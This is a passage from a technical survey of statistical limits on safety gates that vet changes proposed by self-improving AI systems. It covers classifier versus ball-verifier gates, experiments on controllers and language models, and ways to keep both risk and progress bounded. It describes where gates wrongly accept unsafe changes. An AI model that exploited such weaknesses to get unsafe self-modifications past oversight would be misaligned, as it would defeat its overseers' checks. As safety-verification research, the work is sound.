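Moser and colleagues' theorem rules out gates that are right about every possible candidate. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that sometimes make mistakes over a long series of decisions. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a candidate if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts one if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

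- Bounded total risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- Unlimited accepted improvements: a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition keeps the expected number of wrong acceptances finite, and the second prevents the gate from meeting the first by rejecting every change. Scrivens counts every accepted safe change as an improvement, whether or not it makes the system better.

The main theorem concerns *classifier* gates, which measure some features of a candidate and accept it if they look safe. It assumes that any features a safe candidate might have could also belong to an unsafe one. It also assumes that the distributions of features among safe and unsafe candidates stay the same throughout the run.

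Let L(x) be how many times likelier the features x are for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one. The probability of accepting a safe candidate is then the average, over unsafe candidates, of L(x) multiplied by 1 if the gate accepts x and by 0 if it doesn't. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives for any s > 1

aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β = 1 − 1/s and C = (average of L(x)ˢ over unsafe candidates)^(1/s)

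Suppose the gate measures one quantity that follows a bell curve, and its average is one standard deviation higher for safe candidates than for unsafe ones. Scrivens calls this a *separation* of 1. Choosing s = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If the risk at step n is 0.03/n², the total risk is about 5%, and

aₙ ≤ 2.72 × (0.03/n²)^(2/3) ≈ 0.26/n^(4/3)

These terms add up to about 0.95, so even if every candidate were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over an unlimited run.

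The two conditions conflict in this way whenever the risk per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1, provided C is finite for a large enough s. Both can hold if the risk shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). SEA divides its error budget roughly like this, so the theorem does not imply that it must stop accepting changes.

### Eighty-seven acceptances in a million steps

Scrivens also derives an exact limit for runs of finite length, which covers every way of dividing the risk. The best policy is to spread the risk budget B evenly over the N steps. For bell curves with a separation of Δ, the largest possible total of the acceptance probabilities is

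N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

With N = 1,000,000 and B = 1, the gate may accept only one unsafe candidate in a million, so its cut-off must be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. The safe average is one standard deviation above the unsafe average, so a safe candidate must score at least 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average to pass. About 87 safe candidates in a million do.

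| Steps | Most a classifier can accept | Accepted by a verifier that passes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

The figure of 87 assumes that all the candidates are safe. It also assumes a generous budget of 1, which would give the gate about a 63% chance of accepting at least one candidate if all of them were unsafe. With a budget of 0.05, the limit for a million steps falls to about 8.

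The 500,000 in the last column is an assumption about the size of the changes. Scrivens compares classifiers with a *ball verifier*, which accepts any candidate close enough to a version known to be safe. Suppose a controller keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is also safe. In one example, m is 0.326 and L is 44.57, so the radius of the ball is 0.0073.

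The verifier accepts half of the candidates only if the changes are small enough. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports that, for this 240-parameter controller, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter pass about half the time. At 0.01, the size used to test the classifiers, fewer than one in a million pass.

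With a single ball, the gate can also accept an unlimited number of changes, but the system never moves more than 0.0073 from its starting point. To go further, the system has to check a new version thoroughly and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens did this ten times with the same type of controller. The controller's score rose by about 10%, but in the run reported in detail the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050.

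The ball verifier is a simple classifier that measures one feature, the distance from the safe version. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe candidate is closer than the radius, so safe and unsafe candidates don't overlap there. The theorem also wouldn't apply to any other gate that measured a feature with this property, whether it was called a verifier or a classifier.

The experiments with classifiers give the theorem only limited support. None of the 18 classifiers that Scrivens tested met both conditions. One soon rejected everything, while the others kept accepting unsafe candidates, most of them between 49 and 89. But many of the classifiers read all 240 of a controller's parameters, which determine whether it is safe, so safe and unsafe controllers don't overlap in that space. These classifiers failed because they had not learned the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers,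 and the theorem doesn't explain that failure.

### The verifier on language models

The ball verifier is sound only if L is a true upper bound. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated a proven value. For language models, Scrivens estimated L by making small changes, measuring their effects and multiplying the result by five for safety. The claim of zero wrong acceptances for language models therefore depends on the estimate being high enough.

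The first language-model test changed 147,456 parameters added to GPT-2, which has 124 million. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice the starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the verifier accepts about 35% of safe changes.

Fifty successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%. They are also a weak test of the estimate of L, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, whereas dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97. Eight of 100 changes outside the capped ball were unsafe. If any of those eight were within the radius of 97, the estimate of L was too low.

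The second test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters) for 200 steps. 158 steps stayed inside the current ball and needed no further check. The other 42 each triggered a check with ten hostile prompts, which the model passed every time. Training loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75.

When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the finished version was unsafe by this test. If the run had started from a safe version, a sound gate could not have let it end with an unsafe one. Either a change inside a ball was unsafe or the run continued from a version that had failed. Scrivens argues that the experiment tests the mechanism, not the choice of prompts, but a result that changes with the prompts is weak evidence that the model stayed safe. The number of prompts a model passes can also jump after a tiny change to its parameters, so a limit on gradual change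 may not apply to that number.

Estimates also failed in a test with a simulated robot arm among obstacles. In one of five runs, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

### Repeated fresh tests

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for gates like their own, which test each candidate on fresh data and divide a lifetime error budget δ among the attempts. They assume that any result a test could produce is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a useless one. If attempt k has an error level of αₖ, a useless candidate passes with probability at most αₖ, so the actual candidate passes with probability at most C × αₖ. Adding up all the attempts gives

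expected number of acceptances ≤ C × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …) ≤ C × δ

This is the case of Scrivens's inequality in which β reaches 1. It holds however the gate divides the budget, so even a slowly shrinking schedule doesn't avoid it. But it requires C to be finite, a stronger assumption that bell curves don't satisfy.

Suppose each test consists of N comparisons that the candidate either wins or loses. For a useless candidate that wins half the time, every sequence of results has a probability of 1/2ᴺ. No candidate can raise that probability above 1, so C is at most 2ᴺ. With N = 10 and a budget of 5%, the gate accepts at most 51 changes on average, however long it runs. With N = 512, the limit has 153 digits, too large to matter in practice. Wu and colleagues present the result only as a boundary and say it doesn't imply that every system with a lifetime guarantee must stop improving.

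### More evidence for each decision

Both limits assume that the evidence for each decision stays equally weak while the required certainty keeps rising. A gate can avoid them by collecting more evidence as the run goes on.

Suppose the gate in Scrivens's example averages 25 independent measurements of each candidate instead of taking one. This reduces the noise by a factor of five, so the separation rises from 1 to 5. The cut-off is still 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, but it is now below the safe average. About 60% of safe candidates pass, or nearly 600,000 in a million, which is more than the number assumed for the verifier. This works only if the measurements add new information. Running the candidate on 25 new tasks may do that, but reading the same feature of the same code 25 times gives the same number each time.

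The evidence needed to detect a gain of a given size grows slowly with the number of attempts. In the Statistical Gödel Machine's fixed-size test, detecting a gain of 0.02 takes 59,000 pairs of results at the first attempt and about 249,000 at the millionth. But a single score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, so an endless series of improvements would need smaller and smaller gains, which take far more data to detect.

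A safety requirement doesn't run out in this way, because any number of versions can meet it. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies such a requirement to AI agents that make statistical decisions, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. Each new version must keep its false positive rate below about 4.5%. The gate tests each version on newly simulated data in which every positive result is false. The probability that the gate ever installs a version that breaks the limit is at most 0.5%.

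Sun and colleagues prove that the number of simulated datasets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. For a version whose true rate is one percentage point below the limit, their formula gives about 23,000 datasets per scenario at the first update and about 123,000 at the millionth. In trials with ten proposed updates, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% on two tasks without validation, but stayed at or below 4.5% with it. The guarantee covers only the scenarios the gate simulates.

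*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) describes a rule that makes better use of a gate's error budget by passing the error level of each successful test on to the next one. With the schedule of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, a gate that accepts the first two candidates can test the third at 3.75%. This is safe because a correct acceptance uses up none of the allowed risk, and after a wrong one, the error the gate was meant to avoid has already happened. The levels can then add up to more than the original budget, so Wu and colleagues' limit doesn't apply directly. But the accumulated level is lost as soon as a candidate fails its test, and in simulations the rule brought almost no benefit when useful candidates were scattered among useless ones.

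The remaining option is a weaker guarantee, such as the one Feng and colleagues used for medical software, which covers only a moving window and lets wrong acceptances accumulate over time.

### What the theorems leave possible

None of these theorems shows that self-improvement is impossible or that gates are useless. Moser and colleagues' results concern the worst case over all programs. They don't measure how often a real proposer produces a candidate that the gate misjudges, and they don't rule out a sound gate if it is allowed to reject some good changes.

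Restricting the changes can also restore both guarantees. For routines that sort three elements, a gate with a time limit can test each routine on every ordering and accept exactly the correct routines. L3M's permission checks always finish because they inspect the types and declarations in a tool's code rather than everything the tool might do.

Scrivens's limits matter less in short runs. With a separation of 1 and a risk budget of 1, a classifier can accept up to 9 of 100 safe candidates, which may be enough for a system that needs only a few good changes. At a separation of 2, the limit is about 37. The limits don't apply where the permitted changes keep safe and unsafe candidates apart, or where a person examines the cases the gate can't decide.
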